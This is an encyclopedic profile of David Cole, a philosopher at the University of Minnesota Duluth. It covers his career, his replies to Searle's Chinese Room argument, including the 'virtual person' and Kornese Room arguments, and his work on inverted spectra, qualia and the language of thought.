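# David Cole, philosopher of mind at the University of Minnesota Duluth

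## Who is David Cole, and what has his career been?

David J. Cole is an American philosopher of mind who worked for at least two decades at the University of Minnesota Duluth. He is known mainly for his work on the Chinese Room argument, which John Searle published in 1980. Searle argued that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, because a person could follow a program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding Chinese. Cole has written about the argument since 1984, and he wrote the article on it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free online reference work written and revised by specialists. The bibliography *David J. Cole*, on the philosophy portal Philosophie.ch, lists editions of the article from 2004, 2009, 2014 and 2020. Cole has also written on consciousness and on the relation between thought and language.

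### The Chinese Room

Searle was thinking of a kind of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale built in the 1970s. It took in a short story, such as one about a customer in a restaurant, and answered questions about it, including some that the story did not explicitly answer. If the hamburger arrived burnt and the customer stormed off without paying, the program could answer that the customer had not eaten it. Some enthusiasts concluded that such a program understood the story.

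Searle argued against them by imagining himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters are meaningless shapes to him. People outside pass in slips of paper covered in these characters, and a rule book in English tells him which characters to write down and pass out, based only on their shapes. He does not know that the people outside regard the incoming slips as stories and questions, and his own slips as answers. Searle claimed that even if the rules were so good, and he were so quick at following them, that his answers matched a native speaker's, he would still not understand a word of Chinese. The people outside also pass in some questions in English. His answers in both languages look equally good to them, but he answers the English questions by understanding them and the Chinese ones by matching shapes.

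Searle argues that the rule book is a program, and the man in the room does everything a computer does when it runs that program. The man still does not understand Chinese, so running the program is not enough to understand Chinese. A more sophisticated program would not help, because nothing in the story depends on what the rule book contains. Searle later put the point in terms of syntax and semantics, saying that a program handles symbols only by their form, which is never enough to grasp what they mean.

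Searle attacked the view he called Strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer really understands and has other mental states. He did not object to using computers to model thinking, as meteorologists use them to model storms. He accepted that a machine could think, since he counted the brain as a machine, but he denied that anything could think merely because of the program it runs. In his view, thinking depends on causal powers that brains have, and a computer made of other materials would need equivalent powers.

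Strong AI is based on functionalism, a more general position in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists hold that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is, whatever material plays that role. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that in turn leads to wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Nerve cells play this role in people, but something else might play it in an octopus or a machine. A program seems well suited to describing such roles, because it determines which internal states follow from which inputs and earlier states without specifying the hardware. Anyone who thinks a program can capture these roles completely is close to accepting Strong AI, so Searle's argument threatens functionalism too.

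The threat is limited because a functionalist may hold that the roles that matter include links to the world. On this view, a state counts as a thought about hamburgers partly because hamburgers cause it. A man shuffling paper in a locked room has no such links for his Chinese symbols, so his failure to understand them would be evidence against the program only when it runs in isolation.

Other critics disputed the step from the man not understanding Chinese to nothing in the room understanding it. According to the System reply, the man is one part of a system that also contains the rules and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Rapaport (1990), in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, reports that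 Cole grants that neither the man nor the computer understands, but argues that the running program may create another mind, a "virtual person", that does.

### The career record

The record of Cole's career begins with *Thought and Thought Experiments*, published in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in May 1984. The University of Minnesota's research database labels the paper "Externally published", which suggests Cole was working elsewhere at the time. He was in Duluth by 5 April 1990, when William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, mailed a draft of his comments to "Prof. David Cole" at the Duluth philosophy department. Rapaport was due to respond to a paper of Cole's at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in New Orleans three weeks later. If the database label is right, Cole moved to Duluth between 1984 and 1990. The title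 "Prof." doesn't indicate his rank, because American academics use it for assistant, associate and full professors.

Cole's later publications also list him at Duluth. On PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the entries for two of his book reviews, from 2009 and 2011, give an office address in Duluth's A. B. Anderson Hall. His 2010 article *Natural Meaning for Natural Language*, on how the meaning of words relates to the way smoke means fire, also carries a Duluth affiliation. The dated evidence for his time there runs from April 1990 to 2011, but he may well have started earlier and stayed later.

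Web searches turned up no statement of Cole's degrees or dissertation, his posts before Duluth, the year he arrived, his ranks, any term as head of department, the courses he taught or the date he retired. It is a reasonable guess that he trained at the University of California, San Diego. In 1991 he contributed a chapter, "Moore on Skepticism and Common Sense", to a volume of essays in honour of Avrum Stroll, who was a professor there from the founding of its philosophy department in 1963, according to the department's *Chronology*. Such volumes often include a teacher's former students, but they also include colleagues, friends and people who work on the same questions. The *Chronology* lists staff but not doctoral graduates, so it can't confirm the guess or rule it out.

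The PhilPeople profile that lists Cole's reviews of Jerry Fodor and Michael Tye also lists many works by another David Cole, who writes about education and the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. These include books on art teaching and articles on cinema and the Anthropocene. A Duluth address or a match with another bibliography is a more reliable sign that a work is his than a listing on the profile. The Texas A&M University library catalogue gives his full name as David John Cole and his year of birth as 1948 in its entry for *Philosophy, Mind, and Cognitive Inquiry* (1990), an anthology he co-edited.

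The bibliography on Philosophie.ch doesn't include the other Cole's work, and it suggests a career with one very busy period, from 1990 to 1994. Besides the encyclopedia article, it lists seven papers and chapters, including the 1984 paper and six from that period. Three of the six are on artificial intelligence and Searle, two are on the felt qualities of experience, and one is the essay on Moore. The bibliography lists no papers or chapters after 1994, partly because it omits a 2002 chapter on the function of consciousness and the 2010 article.

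### Philosophy and computing at Duluth

Duluth was a better place to work on minds and computers than its size might suggest, largely because of James Fetzer, a philosopher of science in Cole's department. Fetzer started a book series there, *Studies in Cognitive Systems*, on information processing in people, other animals and machines. Its first volume came out in 1988. He also started the journal *Minds and Machines*, which published its first issue in 1991. In *Curriculum Vitae for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Science*, Fetzer counts more than twenty volumes in the book series by January 2000. He also founded the Society for Machines and Mentality, which held its first annual meeting in December 1991 and usually met alongside the eastern division of the American Philosophical Association.

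The journal's editorial policy suited disputes like the one over the Chinese Room. Fetzer encouraged strong stands on controversial issues, invited critical replies to published pieces and allowed important articles to exceed the normal length. He strongly opposed the computer model of the mind, and a collection of his papers is subtitled *Why Minds Are Not Machines*. His cognitive science textbook has a chapter that goes from Turing machines and the imitation game to the Chinese Room, according to the contents list from his publisher, Paragon House. Cole thought that a running program might give rise to a mind, while Fetzer, his colleague, had thought hard about the same argument and leaned toward the opposite view.

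The interest extended to the University of Minnesota Duluth's computer science department, where Timothy Colburn regularly taught artificial intelligence. In 1993 he edited a book with Fetzer and Terry Rankin on whether anyone can prove a computer program correct. Today the university offers a major and a minor in cognitive science through its philosophy programme, and its *Cognitive Science B.A.* lists the philosophy department as the contact. This fits the department's history, but it doesn't show what students could take in 1990 or what Cole taught them.

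Cole published an article in *Minds and Machines* in 1994 and seven book reviews there between 2002 and 2014. No source found lists him as an editor or as holding any other post at the journal.

### The anthology of 1990

Cole's only documented editorial work is *Philosophy, Mind, and Cognitive Inquiry: Resources for Understanding Mental Processes* (Cole, Fetzer and Rankin, 1990), the third volume of *Studies in Cognitive Systems*. It is a companion to the second volume, on natural language processing, which Fetzer and Rankin edited with Jack Kulas. In the preface, Fetzer calls Cole the senior editor and says the book was meant to offer a representative cross-section of the main approaches to the nature of mind and of the people then arguing about them.

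Cole's introduction, "Cognitive Inquiry and the Philosophy of Mind", opens the book. Fetzer describes it as a comprehensive background to the major problems and the rival solutions. A newcomer would have needed that background, because most of the essays had first appeared in journals, where the contributors were writing for other specialists and in several cases arguing with each other.

*Philosophy, Mind, and Cognitive Inquiry* has fourteen essays after the introduction. Daniel Dennett wrote the prologue, a survey of current issues, and Fetzer wrote the epilogue. The other twelve essays are divided into six parts, with two essays in each. The part on computational conceptions of mind opens with "Machines and the Mental," in which Fred Dretske opposes such conceptions. He argues that computers do not even add, because what their symbols mean makes no difference to what the machine does with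 them. Zenon Pylyshyn, one of the leading defenders of the idea that thinking is computation, wrote the other essay.

The next part concerns connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple, interconnected units rather than a list of rules. Paul Smolensky sets out what such networks would explain. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argue that if a certain class of these models is correct, beliefs in the ordinary sense do not exist.

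Fodor and Kenneth Sayre then ask how a state inside a head or a machine could come to have a meaning. Fodor's "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" criticizes the theory, which Dretske and others had developed at the University of Wisconsin, that a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. The theory has trouble explaining error. If a horse on a dark night sometimes causes the symbol for a cow, the theory seems to imply that the symbol means "cow, or horse on a dark night", so applying it to that horse would not be a mistake.

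The remaining parts cover topics other than machines. Roderick Chisholm and Searle write on intentionality, the property that beliefs, sentences and pictures have of being about something. Hilary Putnam and Alvin Goldman discuss whether philosophers can learn anything about knowledge and reason from psychology, and Patricia Kitcher and William Bechtel discuss how the mind relates to the brain. In his epilogue, which had appeared in the journal *Behaviorism* the year before, Fetzer compares three accounts of mentality and favours one that explains it by dispositions, a creature's tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions.

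Dretske, Searle and Fetzer are all sceptical about thinking computers, which is a lot of scepticism for a volume in a series about cognitive systems. Searle's "Intentionality and Its Place in Nature" treats intentionality as a biological phenomenon like digestion. The book doesn't include the paper that introduced the Chinese Room or any of Cole's replies to it.

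## How did Cole come to write about Searle, and why did he change his mind?

Cole first replied to Searle six years before the anthology, in "Thought and Thought Experiments" (1984). The paper was part of a dispute over functionalism that began before the Chinese Room. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as the neurons firing in one brain. If functionalism is true, these calls could amount to a pain, even though none of the callers feels it. Block asked whether anyone could believe that. Searle asks readers to make a similar judgement about one man and a rule book.

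### The conscious neurons

Cole turned these stories around by starting with something that certainly has a mind. He describes the result in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *The Chinese Room Argument*. He imagines that each neuron in his brain is conscious and knows what is happening to it. Its neighbours douse it with neurotransmitters, it fires, and it squirts neurotransmitters at other neurons. The neurons would find it hard to believe that this squirting produces someone who understands English, since none of them understands it, but they would be wrong. Even if they thought only in Chinese, Cole would still understand English and no Chinese. He concludes that when something implements a system, we should not trust its intuitions about what the system can do, and the man in the room is in the same position as the neurons.

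The philosopher David Chalmers, who compiled an annotated bibliography of the field, calls the paper "nice but patchy". He says it uses many thought experiments like Searle's against Searle, and compares Searle's argument to one by Leibniz. Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around in it as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing on other parts, but nothing that explained a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't find a thought there either, but that doesn't show that the brain has none.

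The neuron example weakens Searle's evidence but doesn't support the opposing view. We know that neurons produce minds because we have minds, but we don't know that people can produce them by following rule books. Searle could agree that conscious neurons would be poor judges and still hold that neurons have causal powers that a program lacks.

He could also point out that a neuron is only part of a brain, whereas a man who has memorised the rule book is the whole system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole argued in 1984 that the man would not become the system even then. The result would be more like multiple personality, with one person who knows only English and another who knows only Chinese in the same head, so we could conclude nothing about the Chinese speaker from the English speaker's ignorance.

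Yet in the same paper Cole claimed that Searle in the room does understand Chinese. It is an odd kind of understanding, because Searle can't translate any of it into English. The claim has some merit, because translation requires a link between two languages as well as a grasp of each, and the rule book contains no such link. But if Cole were right, Searle would be badly wrong about what he understands. He would understand the sentence he had written even though he couldn't tell whether he had ordered a hamburger or insulted the cook.

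The claim is also hard to reconcile with the two personalities, since they imply that the one who understands Chinese is someone other than Searle. Perhaps the paper leaned towards both views. Cole may also have read some of his later view back into it when he summarised it for the encyclopedia decades afterwards. An early edition (2004) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also credits the 1984 paper with the point that the man in the room is conscious and a computer's processor is not. In following Searle's story, we therefore take the viewpoint of a component that has no viewpoint in a real computer. The current edition credits this point to Margaret Boden alone.

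Rapaport commented on the paper at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in April 1984 and turned his comments into an article two years later. In *Searle's Chinese-Room Argument*, a reading list for his students, he describes the article as a reply to Cole. In the abstract, which appears in his list of works, *Publications*, he says that several recent objections to Searle miss the point. He proposes to argue instead from a distinction between syntactic understanding, which is handling symbols correctly, and semantic understanding, which involves what they mean.

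Another 1984 paper, "Contingent Materialism", written with Robert Foelber, had more influence on what Cole said next. In it he defended the view that minds are in fact material but need not have been. This view gives a reason not to equate a person with a particular piece of matter. Cole applied the same idea to computers in his next paper on Searle.

### Whose answers are they?

That paper was "Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity", which the journal *Synthese* published in 1991. In its first note, Cole rejects his 1984 position that Searle in the room understands Chinese. He had already revised the paper by June 1989, the date of the version Rapaport cites.

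Cole changed his mind after considering what the people outside ask, which Searle's story leaves vague. Schank's programs answered only a few questions, all in the third person. Searle wanted his conclusion to cover every program, including one that could keep up an ordinary conversation, and in ordinary conversation people ask about each other. Cole imagines them asking, in Chinese, how tall the speaker is, where he lives, what he had for breakfast and what he thinks of Mao. The program and its database determine the answers. Since these don't describe Searle's height or breakfast and needn't match his politics, Searle isn't the one who means them, if anyone does.

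Cole could therefore accept much more of Searle's case than he had in 1984 and still reject its conclusion. He accepts that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese and that no computer will ever understand a language by running a program. But he doesn't accept Searle's further conclusion that running a program cannot produce any understanding at all. A computer's activity might create something that is distinct from the computer, depends entirely on the computation, and does understand. Searle's story doesn't rule this out, because Searle asks only whether he himself understands.

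### The Kornese Room

Cole argues that the speaker would be someone other than Searle mainly by imagining a room that handles two languages. Searle now follows one very large program that answers Chinese questions in Chinese and Korean questions in Korean. No information passes between the Chinese and Korean parts. The Chinese answers express one set of memories, beliefs and desires, and the Korean answers express a quite different set. When asked, each speaker denies knowing the other's language. To the people outside, there are plainly two individuals in the room.

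Rapaport set out the reasoning formally. Let S be Searle, C the speaker of Chinese and K the speaker of Korean.

1. C and K are different individuals.
2. C is S if and only if K is S.
3. So either both of them are S or neither is.
4. If both were S, then C would be K, because identity is transitive: two things that are each identical with a third are identical with each other. But C and K are different.
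5. So neither of them is S.

Transitivity alone shows only that Searle can't be both speakers. To show that he is neither, Cole must also assume that Searle stands in the same relation to each. This is reasonable here, because Searle knows neither language and follows the same sort of rules for both. It would fail if the people outside also wrote to him in English, since he would then answer as himself. In that version, Cole can argue more directly that the Chinese speaker isn't Searle, because the English and Chinese answers express different histories and different knowledge of the world.

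The assumption that C and K are two individuals is easier to attack. The evidence for it is how they talk, but a novelist can write convincing dialogue for two characters without creating any real people. Searle would say that the room contains one man and no other speakers. The Kornese Room can't refute him, because it shows only that the other speakers, if they existed, would not be the man.

Cole had another argument for the same conclusion. Someone else could take over the rule book from Searle in the middle of a conversation, and the Chinese speaker would carry on with the same memories and opinions. So the speaker can't be identical with whoever is following the rules.

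### Virtual machines and virtual persons

Cole borrowed the idea of a virtual machine from computer science to explain what the speaker might be. His example involves two processors of the period, the Intel 8088 and the Z80. Each has its own instruction set, so a program written for one doesn't run directly on the other. Emulation software can make a computer with an 8088 behave as though it had a Z80, so that it runs Z80 programs. This Z80 is a virtual machine, and it exists only because the 8088 is running the emulator.

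A virtual machine can differ from the machine that realizes it. According to the 2004 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, it may respond to different instructions, be slow where the real machine is fast, and cease to exist while the real machine keeps running. One computer can also realize several virtual machines at once. Cole thinks a mind could be related to its hardware in the same way, and he calls such a mind a virtual person. In the Kornese Room, Searle's work would realize two virtual persons.

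This explains why Cole grants Searle that no computer understands. If the computer understood whatever its speakers understood, it would answer yes when asked in Chinese whether it knew Chinese, and no when asked the same question in Korean. Cole thinks it better to say that there are two subjects, each answering truthfully. He rejects the System reply for a similar reason. The man, the rules and the notes make up a single system, which can't be identical with two different people. Having the man memorise the rules doesn't help Searle against this view, because Cole never said that the whole system understood.

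Cole applies the same account to human beings. He holds that a brain's activity realizes a person, but that the person is not identical with the brain or the body. A virtual person would therefore differ from an ordinary one in what realizes it, and "virtual" doesn't mean "pretend" here.

As Rapaport notes, Cole's argument doesn't address whether anyone in the room understands Chinese. He concludes only that if running the program produces understanding, the one who understands is neither Searle nor the computer. Cole also says that Searle was wrong to hold that artificial minds are impossible, but he has shown only that Searle's argument doesn't rule them out. The Kornese Room doesn't show that a program could produce a mind. For that, Cole would need a positive reason to think that the right program is enough for a mind, such as a defence of functionalism.

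### Could the computer understand after all?

Rapaport, commenting on a draft in April 1990, agreed that a virtual person might understand Chinese but denied that this meant Searle didn't. He argued that Searle implements the Chinese speaker but is not identical to it. One man can implement two different speakers without making them the same speaker. Cole could accept all of this, but he would still have a problem, because showing that the speaker is distinct from Searle doesn't show that Searle fails to understand Chinese. Both might understand it, Searle by implementing the speaker.

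Rapaport supports this with the case of a student who follows a complicated procedure on pairs of whole numbers. The procedure finds each pair's greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both. The student has never heard of greatest common divisors, so she computes them without understanding that she is doing so. Similarly, someone can work out a standard deviation by pressing buttons on a calculator with no idea what a standard deviation is. Rapaport thinks that Searle understands Chinese in this indirect and ignorant way, and that his sincere denial is no evidence against it.

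Rapaport extended the point to every level of a computer. His research group had a program called CASSIE, meant to model a mind that uses language. CASSIE ran on a system written in the programming language Lisp, and on some machines another program translated the Lisp into C and then into machine code. Rapaport argued that if CASSIE understands English, so does each machine below it, down to the physical one. In his draft he said that the process, meaning the program as it runs, understands. By the time he wrote his covering letter to Cole, he had decided that the machine running the program does. He was then defending something close to the claim Cole had made in 1984 and since given up.

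Cole replied in the published paper that the computer would have contradictory attitudes. Suppose the Chinese speaker admires Mao and the Korean speaker doesn't. If a machine has whatever attitudes its virtual persons have, this machine both admires Mao and does not. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article makes the same point using a video game with a clever character who understands Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The games console can't have both sets of traits.

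The reply works well for attitudes. Rapaport's examples all involve doing something, and people often do things through tools they don't understand. But a man who follows the rules for a speaker who admires Mao does not come to admire Mao by doing so. Understanding could resemble either an action or an attitude, as one of Rapaport's own comparisons shows. An actor playing Hamlet doesn't really kill the actor playing Polonius, but he does really talk to him. If understanding Chinese is just a matter of handling Chinese correctly, the man at the rule book is doing it. But Cole has the better case on this point, because it is hard to see how anyone could understand a question about his breakfast without taking it to be about his own breakfast, and the man in the room doesn't take it that way.

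Rapaport also doubted that the word "virtual" explained much. Following the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, he pointed out that engineers could in principle build any virtual machine as a physical one. A chip might run the Chinese speaker directly, without emulation. Cole can answer that the speaker would be distinct from the chip too, just as a human being is distinct from a brain. He would then need to explain what sort of thing a person is, and the comparison with a Z80 isn't enough to do that. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, asks which thing would do the thinking if programming made a computer intelligent, and says the question has hardly been discussed. Cole and Rapaport had discussed it in 1990 but didn't settle it.

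Cole's paper also answers J. Christopher Maloney, who had defended Searle in "The Right Stuff" (1987). One of Maloney's objections is that a man can follow the rules of poker and remain one person. But those rules don't provide another childhood or another opinion of Mao. A program for unrestricted conversation would have to provide something like these, and Cole's argument for a second person depends on that.

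The physicist Roger Penrose objected in 2002 that virtual minds are too hard to believe in. He imagined the room expanded to the size of India, with its inhabitants doing the processing. He thought it very implausible that their work would produce a "disembodied" understanding that made no difference to their own consciousness. "Disembodied" is unfair to Cole, whose virtual persons depend on physical activity at every moment. The conscious neurons would make the rest of Penrose's complaint about Cole himself. Penrose also has separate reasons for denying that computation can account for consciousness, drawn from Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems, which the neuron example doesn't address.

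### Cam and the causal powers of processors

Cole discussed another critic of Searle in *Artificial minds* (1991), a five-page paper subtitled "Cam on Searle". The year before, Philip Cam had attacked Searle for concluding that only brains can have intentionality, and had noted that even the little man inside the machine has thoughts about things. Chalmers says Cam misinterpreted Searle, who required only causal powers equivalent to a brain's. Cam's remark about the man's own thoughts also doesn't answer Cole's question, which is whether there could be thoughts that belong to someone else.

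Cole's last paper on Searle from this period, "The Causal Powers of CPUs" (1994), took its title from the idea of causal powers. It appeared in *Thinking Computers and Virtual Persons*, a collection edited by Eric Dietrich. Searle, in the room, does the job of a CPU, a computer's central processor. Cole developed the argument about whose answers the room gives by asking in the paper what causes them. He argued that Searle's beliefs, memories and personality do not affect the content of the Chinese answers. Searle's industriousness matters, since a lazy man would leave the questions unanswered, but a hard-working man with entirely different opinions would send out the same answers.

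## What else has Cole argued about consciousness and thought?

Besides replying to Searle, Cole defended functionalism directly in two early-1990s papers on qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Many critics think functionalism is weakest on qualia.

### Inverted colours

In the "inverted spectrum" thought experiment, two people both call ripe tomatoes red and grass green, and they sort paint samples into the same piles, but tomatoes look to one of them the way grass looks to the other, and vice versa. They would never discover this by talking, because each learned "red" from tomatoes and similar things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* traces the idea to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke.

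The story is a problem for functionalism because two different experiences seem to have the same causal role. In both people, looking at a tomato produces a state that leads them to say "red", so a functionalist must count it as the same state. If their experiences still differ, functionalism leaves out how things look to them.

Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, turned against it partly because of a one-person version of the inverted spectrum thought experiment. A man's colour experience flips overnight, and the sky looks wrong to him. In time he learns to use colour words as everyone else does, and his reactions return to normal. His new experience of the sky now plays the same role as the old one, but Putnam thought it would still be a different experience. He concluded that functionalism is false because such a change is physically possible.

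Cole answered him in *Functionalism and inverted spectra* (1990), which Fetzer reprinted a year later in the collection *Epistemology and Cognition*.

1. If functionalism is true, the causes and effects of an experience determine what it is like.
2. Suppose that something systematically transforms what a person's senses deliver, and the person adapts until his psychological states have the same causes and effects as before. Functionalism predicts that his old qualia will return.
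3. An inversion before he has adapted is no objection, because at that stage the causes and effects have changed too.
4. Only an inversion that persisted after he had adapted would count against functionalism.
5. Whether it would persist is an empirical question, so Putnam can't refute functionalism without experimental results.
6. Experiments in which people wore lenses that inverted the whole visual image suggest that it would not persist.

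Cole also sketched an experiment that would produce an inverted spectrum in someone who had previously seen colours normally.

The sixth step now looks doubtful. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore inverting lenses for several days and reported that things sometimes seemed upright again. But in 1999 David Linden and his colleagues described four people who wore inverting spectacles for six to ten days. They soon moved and reached normally, yet none reported that the world looked upright. They also still interpreted shading as though the image were upside down. Cole could reply that Linden's subjects hadn't fully adapted, since their experiences still had unusual effects. That reply would protect functionalism from the result, but it would mean that experiments of this kind don't support functionalism.

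Cole's terms also seem to leave no result that could count against functionalism, because the effects of an experience include what people say about it. Someone who still complained that the sky looked wrong would not have adapted fully, so the complaint would not count against functionalism. Someone who had adapted fully would say that the sky looked the way it always had, whether or not it did. Still, Cole is right that the mere possibility of an inversion is not enough for Putnam, who needs one that outlasts the adaptation.

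The argument is about a change in one person, so it applies only indirectly to Locke's kind of case. If adapting restored the old qualia, that would suggest that causal roles determine how colours look. In that case, two people with the same causal organisation should see colours alike. Ned Block, who cites Cole's paper in "Wittgenstein and Qualia" (2007), continued to use inverted spectra to argue for qualia.

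### What thinking is like

There seems to be something it is like to think that the bus is late, just as there is something it is like to see a colour. Cole took up this kind of consciousness in *Thought and qualia* (1994), a reply to the preceding article in *Minds and Machines*, by the philosopher Paul Schweizer. On Cole's reading, Schweizer treated the consciousness of thinking as an unexplained secondary quality of events in the brain. Secondary qualities, of which colour and taste are the traditional examples, depend on how a thing affects a perceiver. Cole offered his own theory and argued that functionalism, rather than neurophysiology, was the key to explaining consciousness.

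Cole also criticised a common argument against functionalism, in which critics ask readers to suppose that a system has the same functional organisation as a person but no experience. He objected that this amounts to supposing that functionalism is false, which is what the critics have to prove. *Function and Phenomenology* (1995), by Thomas Clark, quotes this objection against Chalmers, who had argued that we can coherently conceive of any physical process occurring without experience. Clark replies that we can conceive of this only if the process and the experience may be different things, which is the point in dispute.

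Cole's objection removes one argument against functionalism but gives no reason to think functionalism is true. People who knew no chemistry could imagine water without hydrogen and learned nothing about water by doing so, but they also had no grounds to assume that water contained hydrogen. Clark accepts that experience and function aren't obviously identical, but defends their identity as the simpler hypothesis to start from.

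In his reply, *Physicalism, functionalism and conscious thought* (1996), Schweizer defended a weak form of type-physicalism, the view that kinds of mental state are identical to kinds of physical state. He argued that his theory was more fine-grained than Cole's, made weaker assumptions and left more room for empirical methods. The claim that it is more fine-grained is plausible, because two creatures might share a causal organisation but differ physically. The claim about empirical methods is awkward for Cole, who had told Putnam that experiments should decide.

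### Pinker and mentalese

Cole's best-documented argument about thought concerns mentalese, a supposed inborn language of thought distinct from any spoken language. Jerry Fodor proposed it in 1975, and the psychologist Steven Pinker defended it in *The Language Instinct* (1994). On their view, an English speaker thinks in mentalese and translates those thoughts into English to express them.

Cole replied to Pinker in "I Don't Think So: Pinker on the Mentalese Monopoly" (1999). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Pinker gives more than a dozen arguments that natural language is inadequate for thinking. Cole answers them and defends the view that "some thought essentially involves natural language". This view allows for thinking without words and requires only that some thoughts could not occur without them.

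Pinker argues that a gist must be something other than words, because we usually remember the gist of what we read rather than the exact words. Silby's thesis *Revealing the Language of Thought* (2000), which defends a stronger view than Cole's, reports Cole's reply. If two English sentences mean the same because they share a gist in mentalese, we still need to know why the mentalese sentence means the same as the English ones. If the answer is that they share something further, the same question arises about that, and so on without end.

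A defender of mentalese can stop the regress by saying that mentalese symbols get their meanings directly, perhaps from causal links with the world. But then English words might get their meanings directly too, and mentalese would not be needed to explain why two sentences mean the same. Cole's reply is effective on that point, but it doesn't explain what people retain when they forget the wording. Silby adds the suggestion that the brain may store a shorter sentence, or fragments with instructions for rebuilding the original.

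Pinker also asks how anyone could coin a new word if thoughts depended on words. Cole points out that people sometimes coin a phrase because they like its sound, as with "rock 'n' roll". Silby adds that the alliteration exists only in English, so a mind working in mentalese would have no reason to put those two words together. This shows that sound affects which words we choose, but Pinker could accept that and say that the idea of the music came first and the catchy name afterwards. Silby's better answer is that new words often abbreviate descriptions we could already give. "Scuba", for example, began as an acronym for "self-contained underwater breathing apparatus".

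Cole is more convincing about Einstein, who said he thought in visual images. Pinker takes this as evidence that people can think without natural language. Cole replies that if Einstein's thinking was entirely visual, he wasn't thinking in mentalese either, since mentalese is supposed to consist of sentences. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer mentalese to natural language as the medium of thought.

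In *Pinker on the thinker*, an online essay, Cole admits that abstract thought in people who have no language at all would be a "decisive challenge" to his view, but he finds no clear evidence of it. Pinker mentions people without language who rebuilt broken locks. Cole thinks they may have used visual images, and notes that spiders build marvellous things without leading anyone to believe in "spiderese".

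People who lose language as adults provide different evidence. Silby describes Brother John, a man whose seizures temporarily took away his speech, his understanding of speech and even his inner speech. During one seizure, he found a hotel, checked in by pointing to his name on his passport, and ordered lunch by pointing at the menu. Silby suggests that he was still using language unconsciously, but language hidden that deeply would be as hard to find as mentalese. Cole's view doesn't depend on this suggestion, because he never claimed that checking into a hotel requires language.

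Later evidence is harder for Cole to explain. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues reported that three men with severely impaired grammar could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets. This kind of abstract thinking might have seemed to depend on language. However, the men had learned arithmetic while their language was intact, so Cole could still say that they needed language to learn it, though this would be a weaker claim than saying that language is part of the thinking itself.

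Cole continued to write about Fodor's theory. Three of his seven reviews in *Minds and Machines* are of books on concepts or the language of thought: Fodor's *Concepts* (reviewed in 2002), Fodor's *LOT 2* (2009) and Susan Schneider's *The Language of Thought* (2013). Fodor denies that most words have definitions. According to one of the online essays on PhilPeople, this matters because many philosophers think that "bachelors are unmarried" is true by definition. If "bachelor" has no definition, they need another account of why it is true.

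### Inner speech and images

If thought doesn't need mentalese, the obvious candidates for its medium are the words and pictures people notice when they think. Cole wrote about words in a 1997 online essay, "Hearing Yourself Think: Natural Language, Inner Speech and Thought". Inner speech is the silent talk many people notice in themselves, for example when working out whether traffic will make them late. Noticing it doesn't show whether it is the thinking itself or only a report of thinking done elsewhere. A believer in mentalese can say that people first reach their conclusions in mentalese and then put them into English.

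In *Images and thinking*, another online essay, Cole criticises the usual arguments against images as a medium of thought. He begins with early modern philosophers such as Locke, who thought that the mind works with ideas, which Cole describes as "pictures in the head". Behaviourists rejected these pictures, and the functionalists after them preferred a language of thought modelled on the machine languages of computers. Mental images became respectable again in psychology after experiments such as one by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler in 1971. They asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. People took longer to answer the further one object was turned from the other, apparently because they were rotating an image in their heads.

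Even so, most theorists gave images little part in thinking. One objection, from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that a picture does not fix what a thought is about. A picture of a man on a steep path might show him climbing up or sliding backwards down. Another is that sentences combine a limited stock of parts into endlessly many new thoughts, which pictures seem unable to do. Silby, following the philosopher Peter Carruthers, accepts some of this criticism. A mental picture of putting coffee in a bag doesn't indicate whether this happened last night or weeks ago, and no picture by itself expresses "it might rain tomorrow". These examples support Cole's claim about natural language at least as well as they support mentalese, because English has the words "might" and "tomorrow". Images can still contribute to thinking, as they may have done for the people who repaired the locks.

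### What consciousness is for

Functionalists have reason to reject epiphenomenalism, the view that experience is a by-product with no effects. Cole wrote about what consciousness does in *The functions of consciousness*, a chapter in Fetzer's edited volume *Consciousness Evolving* (2002).

"Function" can mean what something does now or what it evolved to do. A heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, but only pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, consciousness might help people plan without having evolved for that purpose. Metapsychology's review of *Consciousness Evolving* says that Cole's chapter barely discusses evolution, which suggests that he was mainly concerned with what consciousness does now.

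In an online essay on Dretske's *Naturalizing the Mind*, Cole explains Dretske's view that many mental states have the function of indicating how things are, and that this function gives them their content. For example, a state that is supposed to indicate that it is dark has the content "it's dark". If the state occurs in daylight, it misrepresents the world, because its function is still to indicate darkness.

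Cole's other reviews cover rival approaches to consciousness and the mind. In 2003 he reviewed Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi's *A Universe of Consciousness*, which links consciousness to rapidly interacting groups of neurons. A functionalist would ask whether anything else that interacted in the same way would also be conscious. In 2010 he reviewed Anthony Chemero's *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science*, which tries to explain thinking without mental representations. If Chemero is right, both mentalese and Cole's alternatives to it are mistaken. In 2011 he reviewed Michael Tye's *Consciousness Revisited*, which defends materialism without relying on special concepts for experience.

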